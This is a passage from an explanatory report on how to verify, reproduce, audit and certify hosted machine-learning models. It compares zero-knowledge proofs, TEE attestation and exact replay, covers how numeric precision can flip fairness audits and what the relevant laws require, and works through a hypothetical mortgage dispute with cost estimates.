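South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, described an early way to establish both claims for a secret model. They wanted to stop a provider from fine-tuning a model for safety, publishing its good safety results, and then serving the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. Their method works as follows:

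1. The provider runs its model on a public test set and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights.
2. It publishes the proofs together, or makes one further proof that they are all valid and add up to the claimed score. The further proof keeps the individual answers secret, so a competitor can't use them to train a copy.
3. Later, a customer can challenge any answer from the live service. The provider then has to prove that a model with the same hash gives that answer to that input.

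Customers don't have to wait for a proof before they see an answer, and the provider makes one only when challenged.

In 2024 the method was practical only for very small models. Proving one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Proving the results of a test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken a month on one machine. Two years later, at *Sable*'s price of 6.4 cents per request, proving 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would cost $64. That price is for a model about 130,000 times as large, but the method doesn't keep the model's weights secret.

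South and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can pass a challenge even if a different model gave the original answer. The proof is made afterwards, and shows only that the provider has the certified model and that this model can give that answer. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper model that agrees with the certified one on 95% of yes-or-no questions. A random challenge then exposes it only 5% of the time, so a customer needs 59 challenges for a 95% chance of catching it. But whenever the cheaper model passes such a challenge, the customer has received the same answer the certified model would have given, so the weakness is less serious than it sounds.

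### Running the test in protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs instead of proofs. The auditor and the provider don't have to trust each other:

1. Both check the attestation report of a newly started TEE. The provider then sends it an encrypted model, and the auditor sends an encrypted test.
2. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.
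3. When the service starts, another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the published record.
4. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

The test questions stay secret, so the provider can't train the model on them.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a 48-fold difference. Schnabl and colleagues put the difference at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with a processor outside a TEE. Confidential GPUs make running a model inside a TEE much cheaper.

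A provider that extracted a chip's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could sign a false test result as easily as a false report about the service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust. But breaking any one of these TEEs would be enough to leak the model and the test.

If the full model doesn't fit in the TEE, the audit can run on a compressed copy. An attestation then shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two perform equally well. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. With a pass mark of 55%, only the full model would have passed. A similarly named proposal, *Attestable Audit* (2026), has the auditor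 test the weights on a confidential GPU. The server's attestation report later includes a hash of the weights it has loaded, and the customer looks for a certified score with the same hash.

### A valid result from a bad test

Neither proofs nor TEEs help if the certifier chose the wrong test. If only ten of 1,000 dosage questions are about children, a chatbot that gets all ten wrong can still score 99%. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a good overall score can hide much lower accuracy for some groups of people.

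A provider that knows the test set in advance can also train a model to pass it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy on a known test set and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. The provider would serve the same model the auditor tested, so every commitment and proof would be valid. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable.

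The remedy is to draw the test from fresh data after the provider has committed to the model. Spot checks of a trace should also be chosen after the provider commits, for the same reason. If the questions are independent of the model, ordinary statistics give the margin of error. A model that answers 95% of 1,000 random questions correctly has a true accuracy within about 1.4 points of that, with 95% confidence. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing a test set once the provider has learned much of it. Secret questions, as in Attestable Audits, help only if they don't come from a public benchmark.

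### The same weights under different arithmetic

A certifier could choose a good test, run it on the right weights, and still certify something other than the service that customers use. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how much the execution contract matters in fairness audits. In these audits, a model scores each person and selects everyone who reaches a threshold, and the auditor compares the results across groups.

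The researchers used public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Their models included the language models Qwen3-4B-Instruct (four billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion). Each language model received a person's record as text, and its score came from the logits of two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The researchers varied the execution contract in two tiers while keeping the stored model, records, threshold and audit program fixed.

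Tier 1 changed only the arithmetic. Strict FP32 uses full 32-bit multiplication, while TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA GPUs, first rounds the numbers to about three significant digits. Tier 2 used settings that providers choose to save money, such as BF16 and the 8-bit format FP8. These settings can also round the weights or require different software, so Zhang and Chu attribute Tier 2's effects to the whole configuration rather than to the arithmetic alone.

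### When a decision can flip

Let s be a person's score under the reference arithmetic, t the threshold, and δ the error that another contract adds. The model selects the person if the score is at least t. The decision can change in only two ways:

- The person loses a place if s ≥ t > s + δ.
- The person gains a place if s < t ≤ s + δ.

In both cases the threshold lies between the old score and the new one, so the distance from s to t can't be larger than the error:

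|s − t| ≤ |δ|.

With a threshold of 0.5 and an error of −0.0004, a score of 0.5003 falls to 0.4999 and the person loses the place. The same error doesn't change the decision for a score of 0.51, which stays above the threshold, or for 0.4997, which was already below it and moves further away.

The share of people whose decisions flip therefore depends on how many have scores near the threshold. If scores there are spread evenly with density ρ, an error of size |δ| flips about ρ|δ| of all decisions. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1, so an error of 0.001 flips about one decision in a thousand.

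If the errors all go in one direction, they can affect groups unequally. When a small neural network ran on an Apple GPU, 31 employment decisions changed, all in the same direction. Of these, 27 involved men, although men made up 54% of the people in the affected range just below the threshold. Zhang and Chu present this as an example of the mechanism, not as evidence of unfairness.

### What changed, and what did not

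Compared with 64-bit arithmetic, strict FP32 changed none of the four-billion-parameter model's 204,204 decisions on any of three GPUs. TF32 changed 41 decisions on an H100 and 39 on an RTX 4090. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so who gained or lost a place depended partly on the GPU. FP8, running in vLLM, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

The 24-billion-parameter model predicted whether each of 20,000 people was employed. The audit compared men and women on two measures and allowed a gap of up to five percentage points on each. The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be employed. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of two such differences, one calculated among people who were actually employed and the other among people who were not.

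| | Strict FP32 | FP8 in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic-parity gap | 5.67 points (fail) | 4.17 points (pass) |
| Equalized-odds gap | 5.15 points (fail) | 3.94 points (pass) |
| Demographic parity, same number selected | 5.67 points (fail) | 5.41 points (fail) |
| Equalized odds, same number selected | 5.15 points (fail) | 4.81 points (pass) |
| Demographic parity, with survey weights | 5.50 points (fail) | 4.78 points (pass) |
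| Equalized odds, with survey weights | 3.53 points (pass) | 2.71 points (pass) |

The model failed the audit under strict FP32 and passed it under FP8. It still failed both tests with BF16 in ordinary research software. Moving to vLLM with BF16 brought the equalized-odds gap below five points, and switching vLLM to FP8 brought the demographic-parity gap below five points too.

Zhang and Chu don't conclude that FP8 is fairer. Part of the improvement came from selecting more people. When Zhang and Chu made the FP8 model select only as many people as strict FP32 did, it failed demographic parity again. With survey weights, which adjust the sample to match the population, strict FP32 already passed one of the two tests.

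The original failures were also uncertain. Given the sample size, the demographic-parity gap under strict FP32 could plausibly have been from 4.3 to 7.0 points, and the equalized-odds gap from 3.3 to 7.0. Both ranges include the five-point limit, so another sample of 20,000 people might have produced a pass with the same arithmetic. At the study's fixed thresholds, every pass-or-fail result that changed was uncertain in this way.

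Audit results generally did not reverse either. In the tests planned in advance, Tier 1 arithmetic changed none of 312 audit results. In a later check with survey weights, TF32 moved one gap from 4.999 points to just over 5. Neither tier changed any result under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

The study gives certifiers good reason to name the execution contract, but not to expect most certificates to fail without it. Checking reproducibility alone would not have revealed the problem, because the FP8 service gave exactly the same scores in all three runs. An auditor who repeated the provider's own run would have confirmed the pass each time.

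### Choosing the contracts before the test

A provider that can choose the contract could try several and report the one that passes. Zhang and Chu therefore want the auditor to list the acceptable contracts before seeing any scores. The list includes the service's own contract, strict FP32 and a reference, normally 64-bit arithmetic. The auditor scores the same records twice under each contract and reports the full range of results. In the employment audit, the demographic-parity gap ranged from 4.17 to 5.68 points across five contracts. This range includes the limit, so whether the service passes depends on the contract. The auditor should then either audit the service's own configuration or narrow the list, and state which it did.

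The extra runs can be cheap. Scoring 20,000 records with the larger model under strict FP32 would cost about $8 at the study's average speed and a GPU price of $3.49 an hour.

The proposal also states clearly when a certificate lapses. The auditor must reopen the audit if the type of GPU, driver, number format, serving program or batching rule changes. The earlier result stands only if the auditor scores the records again and gets the same decisions and results. Zhang and Chu's own records don't fully meet this standard because they omit the versions of some software libraries. An auditor who can reach a model only through an API usually can't confirm these details and should record the contract as unverified.

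### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. According to the compliance site The Art of Service, providers carry out this check themselves for most Annex III uses, such as hiring. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, that is a first-party statement, not certification.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The full paragraph, in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts systems that keep learning in use if the provider had described the changes at the first assessment. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)* explains the term as a change that affects the conformity assessment or the system's intended purpose, and gives retraining on new data as an example.

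It isn't obvious whether moving a model to FP8 would count. The model's purpose stays the same and nobody has retrained it, but Zhang and Chu's audit suggests that such a change could turn a pass into a fail, or the reverse. Often only the provider will know about the change. Neither the paragraph on new assessments nor the Act's main articles on logs require the provider to show that the assessed version produced a particular answer.

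Illinois will require outside audits of large developers of the most advanced models, under a law that focuses on catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines these as certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Developers must also publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. An audit could uncover careless control over which model the company serves. But because it examines the company's conduct, a developer could pass without giving any customer evidence about which model answered.

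Other rules have similar gaps. New York City's audits of hiring software publish selection rates for different groups, but Zhang and Chu note that the audits omit numerical precision. They note the same omission in US guidance on banks' models and in guidance on changes to medical devices, although the medical-device guidance does treat new hardware as a change.

### How aviation links the approval to the product

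Aviation comes closer to what a certificate for a hosted model would need. A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which it gets only if it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Approved software carries a part number, and technicians check it when they load the software.

These rules link the tested design to the installed product through identifiers, inspections and legal penalties. They don't require a proof for each output, so a pilot who sees a runway warning has no cryptographic evidence that the approved program produced it. The aircraft's software normally stays the same until a technician replaces it, so a check at installation remains useful until then. But a company that hosts a language model can replace it between two requests, so customers would need new evidence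 with every answer to know that the certificate still applied.

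## Meeting all four demands in one deployment

A hosted model can change between two loan applications on the same morning, so an applicant who disputes a refusal needs all four demands met for her own request. The example below is hypothetical, but its costs and error rates come from published tests.

### An invented loan application

Ana applies for a mortgage. The lender pays a provider to run a language model on a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contains the lending rules, Ana's details and the question of whether to approve the loan. The model answers with a single token, "yes" or "no".

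Let g be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If only these two words count, the model's score for Ana is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

Greedy decoding picks "yes" when g is above zero, which is the same as approving every score above 0.5. Ana's g is −0.6, so her score is about 0.35 and the lender turns her down. She complains to an ombudsman, who acts as the verifier.

Ana isn't the provider's customer. Any proof or attestation report goes to the lender, whose decision she is disputing, so she depends on rules about what the lender must keep and hand over.

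### From certificate to finding

Before the lender uses the model, a certifier tests it on past applications and signs a certificate with the root of the weights c, the execution contract e and the requirement that the model met. If the certifier tests only for equal treatment of men and women, an inaccurate model could pass, and the later checks would confirm its answers without revealing the problem. On California mortgage records, for example, Zhang and Chu found that a four-billion-parameter model with no training on such records scored a random approved application above a random denied one only 65% of the time. Small models trained on the records did so 89 to 92% of the time.

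The provider then has to run the model with root c. If it switched to an untested version the week before Ana applied, the certificate doesn't help her, even if the ombudsman can verify that the new version rejected her. The lender's instructions need a commitment too, or the lender could add a sentence against self-employed applicants after the certifier's test.

When the model answers, the lender logs the full prompt, the answer, c, e and the time. It sends Ana a signed receipt containing a salted hash of the entry, which stops the lender from rewriting the entry after she complains. The receipt doesn't show which model ran, and Song objects that a receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. If the lender kept only "refused, March 14", the ombudsman couldn't check the answer, because replays and proofs both need the input.

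The ombudsman next checks that model c, run under e, outputs "no" for the recorded prompt. If it doesn't, the ombudsman can fault the provider or the lender's records, but can't assess the decision, since nobody knows what produced it.

Suppose the check passes, and the ombudsman reports that the certified model refused the recorded application. Ana then reads the record and finds that it gives her monthly income as $4,300, when she had written $5,300. Every check passed because y = f(m, x) was true for the recorded x, which was wrong. When the provider runs the model again with the right income, g is +0.03 and the answer is "yes".

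### Three ways to check the run

If the weights are public and the provider serves the model with repeatable arithmetic, the ombudsman can rent the type of GPU named in the contract and replay the request.

If the weights are secret, the provider can serve an integer version of the model and prove its answer with FlashProve. By default, each FlashProve proof covers one greedy token. That is a severe limit for a chatbot, but Ana's decision is only one token long. The provider can wait for a complaint before making the proof. If it fails to produce one by a deadline, the ombudsman counts that against it.

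The provider can also keep the weights secret by running the ordinary model in a TEE. The lender then has to save the signed answer, the attestation report and an independent timestamp on the day it receives the answer.

### What each design costs

The calculation assumes $3.49 an hour for an H100, the on-demand price that Zhang and Chu used. According to *Sable*, FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one such GPU. One request therefore costs

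(223 / 24) × ($3.49 / 3,600) ≈ $0.009,

or 0.9 cents. Pogorelec puts the GPU time at about 72 times that of ordinary serving, so answering the same request without a proof costs about 0.0125 cents.

The other additions are percentages of that base cost. LMSYS measured 34% more time for repeatable serving. In the earlier tests of confidential GPUs, throughput losses included 14% and 39%, which mean 16% and 64% more GPU time. In *Sable*, the integer version took about 70% longer to serve than an ordinary 8-bit one. These percentages come from other models and workloads, so the results are rough.

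| Design | Added to every request | Added for 100,000 applications | Extra for one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, replay | 0.004 cents | $4 | About $28 |
| Secret weights, proof of every answer | 0.91 cents | $910 | Nothing |
| Secret weights, proof only after a complaint | 0.009 cents | $9 | 5.8 cents |
| Secret weights, attestation | 0.002–0.008 cents | $2–8 | Nothing |

The $28 pays for eight H100s for an hour, which should be enough to load a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick and run one request. A single proof costs more than a proof in a batch because it takes about a minute of GPU time. The table leaves out storage and the salaries of the certifier and the ombudsman, which would probably cost far more than the computing.

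All these sums are negligible for a mortgage lender. Proving only the disputed answers costs about as much as attesting every answer, so the lender has little reason to prefer attestation on price.

### Whom Ana has to trust

Whichever design the lender uses, Ana relies on the certifier to have chosen a good test, on the lender to have logged her request, and on the ombudsman to do the check honestly. The rest depends on the design:

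- With replay, she also relies on the software and machines that repeat the run. She can ask a second body to repeat it independently.
- With a proof, she relies on the cryptographic assumptions and on the people who wrote the verifying program. She doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker about the calculation. But only the provider, and perhaps the certifier, can look inside the weights.
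- With attestation, she relies on the makers of the processor and the GPU, on whoever has physical access to the machine, and on whoever reviewed the program that the chip measured.

### How the demands support one another

Ana can't tell whether the certified model refused her, and the certifier can't tell whether the provider serves the model it tested. Pogorelec describes the certifier's problem as the customer's problem in reverse. A single commitment, c, helps with both. The certificate, the log entry and the proof all contain it, so the ombudsman can compare three short values before paying for any computing. If they differ, the certificate doesn't apply to Ana's answer.

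If inference is exactly repeatable, the ombudsman can verify an output by rerunning the model and comparing the results. This matters especially for Ana because her answer is one token long. A statistical test such as Token-DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, so it could assess the provider's service as a whole but not her refusal. With bit-identical arithmetic, the ombudsman can compare the hash of one set of logits and get a definite result.

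Repeatability also makes old records more useful. The ombudsman can rerun an old record with one field changed, such as Ana's income, and know that any difference in the answer comes from that change and not from the server's load that day. With ordinary serving, a shift in g from −0.6 to +0.03 would probably come mostly from the income, but a much smaller shift could come from rounding.

### Exact proofs and the original model

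The integer version that makes a proof possible can differ from the original model more than ordinary compressed copies do. *Sable* compared several versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text. The most likely token matched the original's at 95.5% of positions for an 8-bit floating-point copy, 93.9% for an ordinary 8-bit integer copy, and 86.3% for the provable version. Keeping attention's queries and keys at 12 bits instead of 8 would raise the last figure to 88.6%, but the larger numbers would exceed the range limits that the proof depends on.

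Suppose the lender serves the original model, which outputs "no" for Ana, while the integer version outputs "yes". The provider can't prove the answer it gave, even though it did nothing wrong. Song raises this objection to integer proofs in general, since the two versions can give different outputs on long texts and wherever two tokens are nearly tied. If the lender instead serves the integer version to everyone, the certifier must test that version so that the certificate reflects any loss of quality.

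### Tolerance and close decisions

Ana's corrected application has a g of +0.03. If the ombudsman accepts differences in g of up to 0.08, a replay could give anything from −0.05 to +0.11 and still pass. The check would accept both "yes" and "no", so it couldn't settle Ana's question. Zhang and Chu make the same criticism of *TAO*, whose tolerances leave decisions close to a threshold unresolved.

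A tolerance of 0.08 is realistic for a small change in arithmetic. In the tests with the four-billion-parameter model, TF32 changed no decision more than about 0.082 from the threshold on the logit scale, but FP8 changed one that was 8.4 away. On the mortgage records alone, FP8 changed 1,789 of 69,370 decisions, or 2.6%. A tolerance wide enough to cover every change from FP8 would leave the ombudsman with almost nothing to check.

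The lender can require exact arithmetic, or it can send close cases to a loan officer. Values of g between −0.08 and +0.08 correspond to scores between 0.48 and 0.52. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the loan officer would review about one application in 25. Exact arithmetic gives Ana a repeatable answer, but a lead of 0.03 is still a poor reason to treat her differently from someone just below the cutoff.

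Some lenders could avoid the problem by using a simpler model. Zhang and Chu point to hospital risk scores that add up small whole numbers and compare the total with a whole-number cutoff. The sums are exact in BF16 and every wider format, so these changes in arithmetic can't change which side of the cutoff a patient falls on. A loan scorecard built the same way wouldn't need a GPU, and Ana could check it by hand.

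### Secrets and the auditor's access

The provider wants to protect its weights. The lender may want to hide its instructions so that applicants can't tailor their answers, but the ombudsman has to read those instructions to judge whether they are fair. As a reasonable compromise, the ombudsman could read the full prompt in confidence, while Ana sees her own details and the finding.

Secret weights also make a failed proof hard to investigate. *Sable* points out that when the weights are open, anyone can run the integer model and confirm that a request has no defined output. If the weights are secret, the ombudsman can't tell whether the request has no defined output or the provider is hiding something. The provider can't simply publish an explanation of each failure, because even the failures can leak information. Song shows that if the failure rate depends at all on hidden values, someone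 who sends enough requests can learn something about those values.

### Repeatability and throughput

Arithmetic that gives the same decisions on different GPUs can use much more computing. Zhang and Chu measured a cost of about $42 per million decisions for the four-billion-parameter model in strict FP32, compared with about $6 in BF16 with ordinary research software. For the 24-billion-parameter model, their GPU times work out to about $404 and $18. Part of the gap comes from different attention software. The lender could easily justify paying less than 0.04 cents extra per mortgage application, but a company that runs a popular chatbot could hardly use 22 times as many GPUs.

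A cheaper setup can also look more repeatable than it is. The larger model's decisions were identical in two BF16 runs with vLLM, but four of them changed in a third run. If the certifier had repeated the test only once, it would have concluded that the service was repeatable.

### Updates and lasting certificates

Each new version of the model has a new root, so the old certificate does not cover it. The computing for a new certificate is cheap. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment costs about $2.30 at the same GPU price, and running all 69,370 mortgage applications through the 24-billion-parameter model under strict FP32 would cost about $28. Finding fresh test data and judging the results take longer than the computing. If the provider releases a version every month and the certifier needs six weeks, each version will be replaced before its certificate arrives.

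The lender can insist on one version for a year, but it then keeps that version's faults for the year, and the provider has to keep an old model running. Hardware changes are easier to handle. Under Zhang and Chu's proposal, the auditor's list of contracts can include one the provider plans to move to. The lender could then switch GPUs without a new certificate, provided the auditor reached the same verdict on both.

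### The three designs against the four demands

The ratings are for a deployment in which the certifier tested the version the provider serves, the lender kept the full record, and the proof design uses FlashProve for a one-token answer.

| Design | Verifiability | Reproducibility | Auditability | Certifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, repeatable serving, replay | Met: anyone who rents the right GPUs can check the answer exactly | Met: the same bits on the hardware named in the contract | Partly met: an auditor can examine the weights and rerun requests, but can't be sure the lender logged them all | Met: anyone can match the certified weights and contract to the run |
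| Secret weights, full proof | Met: the ombudsman can check the answer on an ordinary computer | Partly met: the integer version repeats exactly, but only the provider can run it | Partly met: the provider can prove old answers on request, but an auditor can't inspect the weights or rule out missing entries | Met: the proof ties the answer to the certified integer version |
| Secret weights, hardware attestation | Partly met: the evidence fails if someone extracts a chip's key, and nobody can put a number on that risk | Unmet: ordinary arithmetic can change with the batch, and outsiders have no weights | Partly met: a saved report identifies the program and model, but nobody can recreate a lost one or rule out missing entries | Partly met: the link to the certified model is only as reliable as the attestation |
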